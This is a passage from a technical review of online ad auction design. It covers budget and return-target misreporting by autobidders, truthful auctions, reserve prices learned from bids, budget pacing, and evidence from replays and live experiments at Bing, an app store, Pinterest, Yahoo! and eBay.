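Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20 and advertiser 2 has a budget of 49. In one equilibrium, advertiser 1 bids 70 percent of its values and advertiser 2 bids 91 percent. Advertiser 1 wins queries 1 and 2 for a total of 19.11 and can't also afford query 3.

If advertiser 1 reports a budget of 10, it wins queries 1, 2 and 3 in every equilibrium. Its value rises from 42.1 to 72.1, and it pays 10. Advertiser 1's software now bids full value, so advertiser 2 would have to pay 50 for queries 3 and 4 together, just over its budget. Advertiser 2 settles for query 4 and bids about 22 percent of its values, so advertiser 1 gets the other queries cheaply.

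When advertiser 1 reports its true budget, both this better split and the worse one are equilibria. Lying about it rules out the worse one. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) therefore studies weaker forms of truthfulness, which distinguish advertisers that fear the worse outcome from those that hope for the better one.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the problem affects every auction that is truthful in the usual sense, treats bidders symmetrically and keeps the same allocation when all bids are multiplied by the same number. A first-price auction avoids it if the software must bid the same multiple of value on every query. That restriction hurts advertisers in a first-price auction, so they might get around it by splitting a campaign into several with different limits. With two advertisers, neither gains by lying if their values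 are closely enough aligned across queries, which suggests that strong competition on every query weakens the incentive to lie.

### Auctions for private budgets and return targets

A platform could instead design the auction around what the advertiser reports. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, IJCAI 2023) assumes that the platform knows what each ad showing is worth to each advertiser, but not the advertiser's budget B or required return τ. The advertiser wants the most total value V and rejects any outcome that breaks either limit.

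Truthfulness then requires that V never falls as the reported budget rises and never rises as the reported return target rises. It also requires that exaggeration be unaffordable. If a larger reported budget brings more value, the payment must exceed the true budget. If a lower reported target brings more value, the return must be below the true target. Whenever an allocation can be made truthful, the platform can charge

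min(V/τ, B),

which is the most the advertiser would accept. Under Myerson payments, by contrast, a winner usually keeps some profit.

The auction ranks advertisers for each item by v·f(τ), where f is each advertiser's own score function and never rises with τ. The platform then finds each advertiser's critical return, the highest target at which the advertiser would win enough to spend its whole budget.

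Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $10 and could win three items worth $6 each, the first with a target of up to 3, the second up to 2 and the third up to 1.5. At a target of 1.5 it would win all three, and the target would allow it to pay up to 18/1.5 = $12, which exceeds the budget. At any higher target it would win at most two items and could pay less than $8, so the critical return is 1.5.

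- If its true target is 1.2, the budget binds. The platform gives it 10 × 1.5 = $15 worth of items, awarding the third item half the time, and charges $10.
- If its true target is 1.8, it gets the first two items, worth $12, and pays 12/1.8 = $6.67.

With a return target of 1.2, the bidder could get all three items by claiming a budget of $12, but it would have to pay the full $12. With a target of 1.8, it could get $15 worth of items by claiming a target of 1.5, but its return would be below its true target.

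Because advertisers pay the most they would accept, revenue equals liquid welfare, which counts each advertiser's value only up to what it is able and willing to pay. A platform that measures welfare this way does not have to trade it off against revenue, but it still needs separate weights for clicks and user experience.

In simulations with synthetic values, this auction generally earned more than 90 percent of the revenue possible if the platform knew every budget and target. It also earned more than repeated first-price and second-price auctions in which advertisers misreported their targets. But the score functions need tuning. Xing and colleagues tuned them for 40 advertisers of mixed types and 200, 1,000 or 1,600 items, and each version did well only with the number of items it was tuned for. When items were plentiful, scores tuned for scarce items gave too many of them to a few advertisers.

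The assumption that values are public doesn't always require the platform to know how much a sale is worth to an advertiser. If every sale is worth the same to the advertiser, it can state its target as a maximum cost per sale. The assumption fails when some sales are worth more than others for reasons only the advertiser knows.

*Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats both an advertiser's value and its required return as private. In its model, advertisers maximize profit in a single auction for one item, but refuse to pay more than their value divided by their required return (v/τ). An advertiser with a value of $12 and a required return of 1.5, for example, will pay at most $8. In a truthful auction without lotteries, essentially only this cap can determine who wins, so the platform can't favour an advertiser with a lower cap on the grounds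 that its value is higher.

To maximize revenue among such auctions, the platform can run Myerson's auction with caps in place of values, but it has to handle ties differently. An ordinary bidder gains nothing by winning at a price equal to its value, but an advertiser with a value of $12 and a cap of $8 would gain $4 by winning at $8, so it would exaggerate its cap to break a tie. Zhuang and colleagues remove this incentive by slightly raising both the winning threshold and the price. As the increase shrinks, revenue approaches the most that any truthful auction without lotteries can earn. It is also at least 1/r of the maximum with lotteries, where r is the highest return any advertiser might require. If r is 1.5, that is two thirds.

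Although GSP is not truthful in general, it is truthful for a value maximizer whose return target applies to each auction separately, as the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues notes. Such an advertiser wants the highest slot that costs at most v/τ per click, and a bid of v/τ wins that slot. GSP is generally not truthful when the target applies to the whole campaign, because the advertiser can offset expensive clicks in one auction with cheap ones in another.

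### Value predictions as reserves and boosts

Overbidding can also lower welfare. Suppose query 1 is worth $10 to advertiser A and nothing to B, and query 2 is worth $1 to A and $10 to B. Both are value maximizers with a required return of 1. If A bids 11 times its values and B bids its values, A wins query 1 for nothing and query 2 for $10. A pays $10 for $11 of value, and B can't outbid A's $11 bid on query 2 without missing its target. Welfare is $11 instead of the possible $20. As A's value for query 2 shrinks towards zero, the share of the maximum welfare achieved falls towards one half, which is the lowest possible under VCG when every advertiser bids a fixed multiple of its values.

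A reserve price can prevent this. If the platform knows roughly what query 1 is worth to A and sets a reserve of $8, A has only $2 to spare and can no longer afford query 2. B wins it, and welfare rises to $20. A reserve of just over $1 would be enough. A reserve can't raise welfare this way when bidders maximize profit, because it doesn't change their bids in a truthful auction.

Balseiro, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World*, turn this into a general guarantee. Their platform has a prediction of each value that is at least a fraction δ of the true value but never reaches it. It can use the prediction as a personal reserve, or add a multiple of it to the advertiser's score as a boost. A boost works like the quality term q in earlier sections and lowers the advertiser's price by the same amount. The table gives guaranteed shares of the maximum welfare:

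| Auction | Welfare | Welfare if δ = 0.5 | Welfare if δ = 0.8 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG with reserves | 1/(2 − δ) | 67% | 83% | δ |
| VCG with boosts | 1/(2 − δ) | 67% | 83% | no guarantee |
| VCG with both | (1 + δ)/2 | 75% | 90% | δ |
| GSP with reserves | δ | 50% | 80% | δ |
| GSP with both | (1 + δ)/2 | 75% | 90% | δ |

The result in the last row assumes that every advertiser is a value maximizer and bids a fixed multiple of its values. The other results allow any mix of value and profit maximizers. None of the results requires an equilibrium, as long as no advertiser uses a bidding strategy when another strategy would always do at least as well.

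Predictions used as reserves must not be too high, because a reserve above an advertiser's value can shut out the rightful winner. A platform whose predictions may be off by 10 percent in either direction can divide them by slightly more than 1.1, which gives a δ of about 0.82.

The revenue guarantee is high because the platform already knows most of what it would otherwise have to learn from bids. With δ = 0.8, every winner pays at least 80 percent of its value, so profit maximizers keep at most 20 percent of that value as profit. In simulations based on a search engine's auction data, with artificial return targets, reserves raised welfare only after the bidding software had adjusted. Boosts raised welfare immediately, but part of the gain later disappeared.

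The survey also shows that if showing an ad imposes a cost on users, welfare under VCG with value maximizers can be an arbitrarily small share of the maximum. Suitable reserve prices again restore a fixed share.

Balseiro and colleagues leave open how the platform learns its predictions. If it learns them from past bids, advertisers have a reason to distort those bids.

### Reserves learned from past bids

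A platform can set a reserve by choosing the price that would have earned the most from past bids. Suppose three advertisers with values of $10, $9 and $4 enter a second-price auction without a reserve today, and tomorrow the platform offers each of them one click at the price it learned from today's bids. If they bid honestly, a price of $10 would have earned $10, $9 would have earned $18 and $4 would have earned $12, so the platform chooses $9. The first advertiser makes $1 today and $1 tomorrow.

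If it bids $5 today, it loses the auction, but the best price for bids of $9, $5 and $4 is $4, so it makes $6 tomorrow. Each sale is truthful on its own, but together they reward a low bid. The same problem arises when the platform estimates the virtual value from past bids, since low bids make the whole distribution look lower.

*Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2014) shows that a constant reserve price is best when values are independent draws from one known regular distribution. Learning helps only when the platform is unsure of the distribution, and researchers have proposed several ways to limit manipulation in that case.

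**Large markets.** One bid among many thousands usually has little effect on the learned price. Deng, Lavi and colleagues (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, bound the average share by which an advertiser that controls m of N bids can lower it. If f/(1 − F) never falls as the value rises, the bound is of order

m·log³N/√N.

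It shrinks to zero as N grows, but slowly. With m = 1, a million bids and natural logarithms, the expression is about 2.6 without the unknown constant, so it doesn't show that a market of that size is safe. The method also ignores prices that only a small top fraction of the bids would meet, so that a few high bids can't set the reserve.

In this design, the platform first runs auctions without a reserve to collect bids, then fixes the reserve for the remaining auctions. An advertiser loses little by underbidding in the first phase if it is too short, and the platform gives up revenue if it is too long. Deng and colleagues prove that, with the right length, both the gain from lying and the share of revenue lost shrink to zero as the number of auctions grows.

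**Leaving out the bidder's own data.** In a large field experiment at Yahoo!, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz dropped the highest bid of each auction when they estimated the distribution. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh point out that Ostrovsky and Schwarz didn't formally analyze how this affects incentives. In the example, the first advertiser can still lower the price by bidding less. With honest bids, the remaining bids of $9 and $4 lead to a price of $9. If the first advertiser bids $5, the platform drops the $9 bid instead, and the price is again $4.

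Computing a separate reserve for each advertiser from its rivals' bids removes the direct incentive to change a bid to influence one's own reserve. The first advertiser then faces a reserve of $9 whatever it bids. But the second, which would pay $9, can't buy because its reserve is $10, the best price for its rivals' bids of $10 and $4. Such errors shrink with more bids. An advertiser might still bid high to raise its rivals' reserves and weaken their competition. According to Deng and colleagues, later work by Kanoria and Nazerzadeh uses personal reserves, which require at least two bidders per auction and charge different advertisers different prices.

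Pooling bids from many keywords dilutes each bid's influence on the reserve price, but the resulting reserve may suit none of the keywords. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh propose a reserve that rises once, permanently, when any bid exceeds a set threshold. In their model, the items are either all high-value or all low-value, and the platform doesn't know which. The rule is approximately truthful if advertisers compete and the two types differ enough. In their numerical examples, it earned up to 23 percent more than second-price auctions with a fixed reserve. Other designs use differential privacy, which limits how much any one bid can affect the result. *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (2025) cites an algorithm by Drutsa for repeated second-price auctions whose losses against strategic bidding grow only with log log T over T rounds.

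Advertisers also have to worry about the platform acting strategically. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) aims to design bidding software that is robust to a platform that can change the auction format from round to round.

### Budget pacing

Pacing scales down a campaign's bids to spread its budget over time. *GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (2026) defines equilibrium so that an advertiser's bids are scaled down only if it spends its whole budget on average.

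In practice, software has to find the right scale while the auctions are running. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes a method by Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur for a profit maximizer that bids v/(1 + λ). After each auction, λ rises if the payment was above the average budget per auction and falls if it was below. With a budget of $100 for 1,000 auctions, that average is 10 cents. If the step size is 0.03 per dollar and λ starts at zero, a payment of $1 raises λ by 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027 and lowers the next bid by almost 3 percent.

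If the platform paces campaigns through the rank score, critical-bid payments make each auction truthful only for the given pacing rates, as noted earlier.

Suppose an advertiser values a click at $10 in each of two auctions, and the best rival scores are 9 and 4. Its pacing rate starts at 1, but the platform cuts the rate to 0.3 if the advertiser spends $9 in the first auction. An honest bid of $10 wins the first click for a profit of $1, but the same bid scores 3 in the second auction and loses. If the advertiser instead bids $8 in the first auction, it loses there but keeps its rate of 1, then wins the second click for $4 and makes a profit of $6.

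Sarkar tested critical-bid payments with a reserve in the simulated on-device auction described earlier. In all 420 runs, no advertiser could gain by lying in a single auction if the pacing rates were held fixed. All bids in the simulations were honest, so the results don't show what advertisers would do if they anticipated how their bids affect later pacing rates.

Pacing also depends on up-to-date spending data. In Sarkar's main simulation, campaigns had budgets of a twentieth of what they would otherwise have spent. When devices received spending data one time step late, or about 14 minutes of a day, the campaigns overspent by about 18 percent in total. Even with budgets at half of unconstrained spending, they overspent by 107 percent when the delay was 50 steps.

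When many advertisers pace at once, their bids may never settle. The survey cites an example in which the bids of three automated bidders cycle forever, although an equilibrium may exist. But if all advertisers are profit maximizers with budgets and use the Balseiro–Gur method, liquid welfare is at least half of the maximum, whether or not the bids converge.

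## How large the trade-offs are in simulations and live experiments

How much revenue a platform gives up for more welfare or clicks depends on its advertisers and users, so theory alone can't determine it. Researchers have estimated it by simulating auctions, rerunning logged auctions under new rules, and changing live systems for some users. Several studies find sizeable gains for users with little or no loss of revenue, usually where the platform adapts its choice of ads to the query or the user. None of the live experiments isolates the effect of a truthful payment rule.

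### Simulated auctions

Roberts and colleagues simulated eight advertisers competing for three slots. They drew values per click and ad effects independently from a uniform distribution on [0, 1] and assumed that bids settle in the lowest symmetric equilibrium of GSP. They varied the reserve, and for squashing also the exponent, to trace the combinations of revenue, welfare and clicks that each ranking rule can reach.

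For any given level of welfare or number of clicks, ranking by w(b − r) earned more revenue than squashing or ranking by wb with either kind of reserve. When ranking by wb, a per-click reserve gave better trade-offs than a per-impression reserve. Across all rules and reserves, the plots cover revenue from 0.58 to 0.68 and welfare from 0.82 to 0.96, so within that range the choice of rule changes either by at most about 17 percent.

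The researchers repeated the exercise with Lahaie and Pennock's lognormal distribution, fitted to Yahoo! data. This distribution has correlated values and ad effects, and it violates the assumptions of the theorem that favours w(b − r), but that rule still performed best. The plotted range was wider, at about 35 percent for revenue and 25 percent for welfare.

Bachrach and colleagues ran the same two simulations but compared rules that show the same number of ads. Of the rules they tested, wb with a per-impression reserve always gave the most welfare and the most clicks. A rule with two parameters, w(b − r) with a per-impression reserve, always gave the most revenue.

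The introduction to their paper instead says that ranking with a per-impression reserve usually wins on revenue as well. The results section is more reliable because it agrees with their theorem on capping the number of ads. For uniform values, the theorem's revenue-maximizing rule is the two-parameter rule with r = ½. The theorem also implies that ranking by ad effect alone would bring even more clicks for the same number of ads, but the simulations did not include that rule.

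*Optimizing Trade-offs Among Stakeholders in Real-Time Bidding by Incorporating Multimedia Metrics* (Chen, Chen and Kankanhalli, 2017) simulates banner ads on pages from AOL and YouTube. The simulated platform first runs a second-price auction to find what each advertiser would pay. It then shows the ad with the highest weighted sum of six measures, including that payment, the advertiser's profit, the click-through rate and the ad's relevance to the page. On AOL pages, revenue fell by 5.5 percent while click-through rates rose by 27 percent, relevance by 18 percent and advertisers' profit by 2 percent. On YouTube pages, revenue fell by 6.9 percent and click-through rates rose by about 25 percent.

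The gain in clicks is probably larger than it would be in a real auction. The researchers drew click-through rates at random, so the highest bidder's ad was no more likely to attract clicks than any other. In a real auction, advertisers would tend to bid more per showing for ads that attract clicks, which leaves less to gain by choosing an ad other than the highest bidder's. The payment rule also isn't truthful, as the researchers acknowledge. The winner pays the highest bid below its own, so an advertiser chosen for its relevance could lower its bid and pay less.

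### Replays of Bing auctions

In a replay, researchers apply a new rule to the bids and click predictions in a platform's logs and recompute the slots and prices. Roberts et al. and Bachrach et al. both did this with data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. Unlike the simulations, the logs include advertisers that come and go, run out of budget, or bid on many queries at once. The logs don't include advertisers' true values, so a replay can't measure welfare.

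| Auctions | Roberts and colleagues | Bachrach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One keyword, over 500 bidders | w(b − r) consistently earned more than wb with the same per-click reserve | All rules earned similar revenue, but a per-impression reserve earned more when few ads appeared |
| One keyword, under 10 bidders | wb with a per-click reserve earned more at some reserves, w(b − r) at most others | With a per-impression reserve, revenue was almost the same however many ads appeared |
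| All keywords, one week | w(b − r) earned the most for a given number of clicks, and a per-impression reserve reduced both | A per-impression reserve gave the most clicks for a given number of ads, and a per-click reserve the most revenue over most of the range |

In the first comparison, plotted revenue varies by less than 5 percent for the keyword with more than 500 bidders. For the keyword with fewer than 10 bidders, it ranges from almost nothing to the maximum, because a higher reserve can exclude most of the market.

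The exceptions in the small market come from advertisers that bid the same round numbers. If several bid exactly $1, a per-click reserve of $1 makes them pay their full bids, and a reserve of $1.01 removes them all. Roberts and colleagues doubt that a platform would choose such a reserve, which turns the auction into one where advertisers pay what they bid. When ads are ranked by w(b − r), those that barely meet the reserve rank low, so revenue from them starts to fall before the reserve reaches their bids. A platform that tunes r on past data is therefore less likely to set it just below a particular bid.

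Replays hold bids fixed, which can hide much of a reserve's effect. In the earlier example, the slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and the advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. In the lowest symmetric equilibrium of GSP, the second advertiser bids $3 and the third bids $2, so the platform earns $800 an hour. A reserve of $2.50 removes the third ad. In a replay, the second advertiser would then pay $2.50 per click instead of $2, raising revenue to $850. But the higher price makes the second slot less attractive, so the second advertiser would raise its bid to $3.25 to compete for the top slot. Revenue would then be $900, a gain of $100 rather than the $50 measured in the replay.

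According to Roberts and colleagues, Edelman and Schwarz argued in 2010 that reserve prices generally raise more revenue by prompting higher bids than by directly raising prices. A replay can underestimate revenue because it misses those higher bids, but it can also overestimate revenue because it ignores advertisers that leave when prices rise. It is still useful when advertisers react slowly, because it estimates what will happen before they react.

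### More ads on each page

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) analysed a 66-day experiment in an Android app store with about 40 million monthly users. The store normally showed one ad above its unpaid search results. From September 2023, the store randomly assigned more than five million users to pages with one to six ads and kept each user in the same group throughout. It ran a GSP auction for every search and charged advertisers for each install.

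| Ads per search | Revenue per user | Installs per user | Share of users searching on a given day | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.72 | 3.19 | 4.95% | 5.14 |
| 2 | 41.61 | 3.15 | 4.92% | 5.16 |
| 3 | 44.54 | 3.13 | 4.89% | 5.30 |
| 4 | 46.39 | 3.10 | 4.87% | 5.31 |
| 5 | 49.47 | 3.06 | 4.85% | 5.28 |
| 6 | 51.18 | 3.03 | 4.84% | 5.31 |

With six ads instead of one, revenue per user rose by 43 percent, total installs from ads and unpaid results fell by 5 percent, and the share of users searching on a given day fell by 2.2 percent. The revenue figures include a secret scaling factor, so only their ratios have meaning.

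Searches per user rose by 3.3 percent, probably because users had to search again when the first page didn't show the app they wanted. Experiments at Bing found the same pattern. A platform that measured user benefit by the number of searches would have counted this harm as an improvement.

The first extra ads earned more revenue per lost install than later ones. Going from one ad to three brought in about 140 units of revenue per lost install, and going from three to six about 65. A concave frontier would produce this pattern. But the estimated losses are 0.06 and 0.10 installs per user, with standard errors of about 0.015, so chance could account for part of the difference.

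The effect of extra ads on revenue also differs widely from the average on some queries. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan divided 10,000 queries into three groups by how often users who saw a single ad installed the advertised app. Installs fell by similar proportions in all three groups as the number of ads rose. Revenue rose steadily with the number of ads in the group with the highest install rates, but in the lowest group, extra ads didn't raise revenue, and three or four ads reduced it. They suggest that the extra ads drew attention away from the best one without bringing in enough installs of their own. Showing fewer ads on those queries could help users without reducing the platform's revenue.

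Other experiments that Rashid and Yoganarasimhan summarize found costs of different sizes:

- On a shopping site, removing all ads raised transactions and commissions, but not by enough to replace the lost ad revenue.
- On a search engine, cutting the average number of ads above the results from 1 to 0.83 reduced ad revenue and had no significant effect on clicks.
- On a music service, more ads reduced listening and led more users to leave in the long run.

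Sixty-six days may be too short to see such departures in the app store. In the groups with four or more ads, engagement was still slowly declining during the experiment. The revenue effect may also change once advertisers adjust. Most of the store's users were outside the experiment and still saw one ad, so advertisers had little reason to revise their bids for pages with several ads.

### Choosing the number of ads for each query

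After the experiment, the store introduced a rule that Rashid and Yoganarasimhan call locally adaptive ad load. For each query, it averages the revenue and installs per search over the last three days, separately for each number of ads from one to six. It then picks the number with the highest value of

0.01 × revenue + installs.

One install therefore counts as much as 100 units of revenue. The researchers took this weight from the average slope of the trade-off in the first experiment, because they had no data on an install's long-run value to the store. If a query has fewer than 100 searches in the three days, the rule shows four ads.

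In an invented example, showing six ads earns 84 units per search and brings 0.27 installs, for a score of 1.11. Showing two ads earns 36 units and brings 0.50 installs, for a score of 0.86, so the rule shows six. If a major brand then stops advertising, six ads might earn only 36 units and bring 0.18 installs, for a score of 0.54. Two ads would score 0.80, so the rule would switch to two.

The store used the rule for 90 percent of its users and kept the rest on fixed numbers of ads. The table covers 8 to 29 December 2023:

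| Policy | Revenue per user | Installs per user | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 ad | 25.80 | 2.152 | 2.410 |
| Always 3 ads | 31.17 | 2.101 | 2.413 |
| Always 5 ads | 36.11 | 2.064 | 2.425 |
| Always 6 ads | 36.68 | 2.054 | 2.421 |
| Adaptive | 36.13 | 2.127 | 2.488 |

The adaptive rule showed 3.1 ads on average. It earned as much revenue as always showing five ads and brought 3 percent more installs. Compared with always showing three ads, it earned 16 percent more revenue and brought 1 percent more installs.

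The fixed policies are nearly tied on the weighted sum because the weight matches the slope of the trade-off between them. The gain therefore comes from moving ads from queries where they earn little to queries where they earn a lot. The theorem on capping the number of ads leads to the same reallocation, because it applies one minimum score to all queries. The rule also adapted over time. On 315 queries where the brand in question advertised only part of the time, it produced more revenue and more installs than any fixed number of ads.

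The adaptive rule would complicate a truthful auction. It sets the number of slots based on recent revenue, which depends on recent bids, so an advertiser that plans ahead might misstate its value now to affect how many slots are for sale later.

### Learned weights at Pinterest

Pinterest ranks ads by an additive score with a per-impression reserve, according to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender*. The score is

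wb + Σ γₖpₖ,

and an ad can appear only if wb is at least ρ. Here w is the probability of whatever action the advertiser pays for, such as a click or a purchase. Each pₖ is the probability of an action that indicates value to the user, such as a click or a click that leads to a visit of more than 30 seconds, and γₖ is its weight.

Pinterest's managers used to set the weights by hand, the same for all users. In the new system, a neural network uses the user's profile, past activity and context to pick one of 1,000 combinations of weights and reserve for each request. To train it, Pinterest applied random combinations to at most 0.5 percent of requests and recorded a reward for each, equal to wb plus an estimate of the value to the user.

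Yang and colleagues tested five versions of the reward and compared three of them across all campaigns. The main version varied the user-value weights by campaign type. The second left out user value, and the third kept the weights on clicks and long clicks the same across campaign types.

| Reward | Measured on | Revenue | Click-through rate | Long clicks per showing | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
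| Main version | Whole platform | +0.27% | +1.62% | +1.03% | +0.67% |
| Main version | Treated segment | −0.16% (not significant) | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| No user value | Treated segment | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Same click weights for all campaigns | Treated segment | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

Leaving out user value raised revenue by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the main version and lowered the click-through rate by more than 10 points, so including it gave up very little revenue for a much higher click-through rate. However, part of the improvement comes from replacing manual weights that were probably not on the Pareto frontier. It is also unclear why revenue rose across the platform when it did not rise significantly in the treated segment.

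The version without user value was trained to maximize wb, which uses the bid instead of the price. As shown earlier, maximizing wb maximizes welfare if bids equal values, so this version did not really test revenue maximization. Its training gave the network no incentive to put weight on the user terms or to set a reserve that raises prices. Training on actual payments might have produced more revenue, in which case the revenue lost by including user value would look larger.

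Shared weights worked badly for campaigns that pay per showing. Their click-through rate rose by 15.9 percent, but revenue fell by 1.4 percent and showings by 2.4 percent. When Yang and colleagues dropped user value for these campaigns and scaled up the revenue part of the reward, the losses disappeared, but the click-through gain shrank to 1 percent.

### Reserve prices at Yahoo! and new listings at eBay

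The best-known earlier experiment concerns only revenue. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, estimated the distribution of advertisers' values from past Yahoo! bids and used Myerson's theory to calculate reserve prices. According to the blog post *Reserve prices in ad auctions* (2010), Yahoo! introduced these reserves for a randomly selected treatment group and kept the old 10-cent reserve for a control group. Revenue increased substantially.

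Yahoo! applied the reserves as minimum scores, which are per-impression reserves, and didn't change the order of the ads. Two differences could explain the apparent conflict with the Bing replay, in which a per-impression reserve reduced revenue. The replay used one reserve for all queries, while Yahoo! based its reserves on estimated values for many different queries. Advertisers at Yahoo! could also raise their bids in response, which a replay doesn't allow. The experiment therefore supports setting reserves by query, but it doesn't show that a per-impression reserve is better than w(b − r).

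In a field experiment with banner ads, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* found that reserve prices raised a large publisher's revenue by 35 percent compared with having none. It also found evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of showings to reach enough people. Such an advertiser might respond to a higher reserve by bidding more, whereas in the standard model it would drop out. Accounting for this when setting reserves raised revenue by another nine percentage points.

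eBay's test concerns which listings can appear as ads. Kocher and Arun (2026), in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings in E-Commerce*, describe a change that let items in eBay's own auctions compete for ad slots with items at fixed prices. For the revenue part of the ranking, the system multiplies the probability of a sale by the item's current price and by the share of the sale price that the seller pays for advertising. Two measures of ad revenue rose by 0.43 and 1.24 percent, a platform measure rose by 1.02 percent, and two measures of ad quality rose by 0.21 and 0.13 percent.

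Kocher and Arun don't disclose exactly what these metrics are. The test also added new ads instead of changing the weights on eBay's goals, so revenue and quality could both rise, and the results don't show how much of one eBay would have to give up for more of the other. Kocher and Arun are also inconsistent about the source of the gains, first attributing them mainly to queries dominated by auctions but later reporting that revenue rose mostly on queries with a mix of auctions and fixed prices.

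### Price increases at Google

The antitrust case *United States v. Google* offers evidence on how far a dominant platform can raise prices before advertisers react. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" for text ads in search, as quoted in slides from the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. He wrote that Google had raised prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks to its ad auctions". The only apparent limits were "potential advertiser outcry and bad publicity", as quoted in AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286-Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google*.

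These findings weaken one reason for putting weight on welfare. Bachrach and colleagues argue that a platform should care about advertisers because they can go elsewhere. If price increases remain profitable because advertisers have nowhere comparable to go, the platform has little reason to avoid raising prices for the sake of long-run revenue. It would then need another reason to put weight on welfare, such as regulation or concern for advertisers themselves.

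Mehta also found that advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching. Both changes make it harder for advertisers to work out what a click is worth, which they need to know to bid well even under a truthful payment rule.

### Comparing the results

According to these studies, a single setting for a whole platform wastes revenue, user value or both. In the app store, adapting the number of ads to the query worked better than any fixed number. At Pinterest, weights that varied by user and request raised clicks with no significant loss of revenue in the treated segment. The Yahoo! experiment also suggests that tailored settings help, since it based reserve prices on estimates for individual queries.

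The sizes of the trade-offs are harder to compare because the percentages have different bases. Pinterest's 10 percent increase in click-through rate covers only ads. Showing one ad instead of six in the app store gives up 30 percent of revenue for 5 percent more installs, but this counts all search installs, of which ads make up about 2 percent. The 5 percent increase is therefore more than twice the total number of installs from ads, and comparing the percentages directly makes the app store's trade-off look worse than it is.

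None of the live experiments measured welfare, because none observed what clicks or sales were worth to advertisers. None compared a truthful payment rule with another rule for the same ranking either:

| Platform | What the test changed | What advertisers paid |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! | Reserve prices | GSP prices in both groups |
| App store | Number of ads | GSP prices per install in all groups |
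| Pinterest | Weights and reserve | Payment rule not specified |
| eBay | Which listings could appear as ads | A preset share of the sale price |

The banner ad experiment also varied only the reserve. The app store experiment comes closest to testing truthfulness, because GSP is truthful with one slot but not with several. Moving from one ad to two therefore changed the incentive to bid honestly as well as the number of ads. But the store assigned users to groups at random, and advertisers presumably couldn't bid differently for each group, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

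Any test of payment rules that splits users at random would have this problem. Suppose a platform uses GSP in the example with values of $10, $4 and $2, and the second and third advertisers bid $3 and $2. It earns $800 an hour. If it switches a random group of users to VCG payments while the bids stay the same, revenue from that group falls to a rate of $700 an hour, an apparent loss of 12.5 percent. If it switched all users, the second advertiser could safely raise its bid to $4, and revenue would return to $800. To measure the effect of truthful payments, a platform would have to assign whole keywords or separate markets to each payment rule, keep the ranking rule the same, and wait for bids to adjust.
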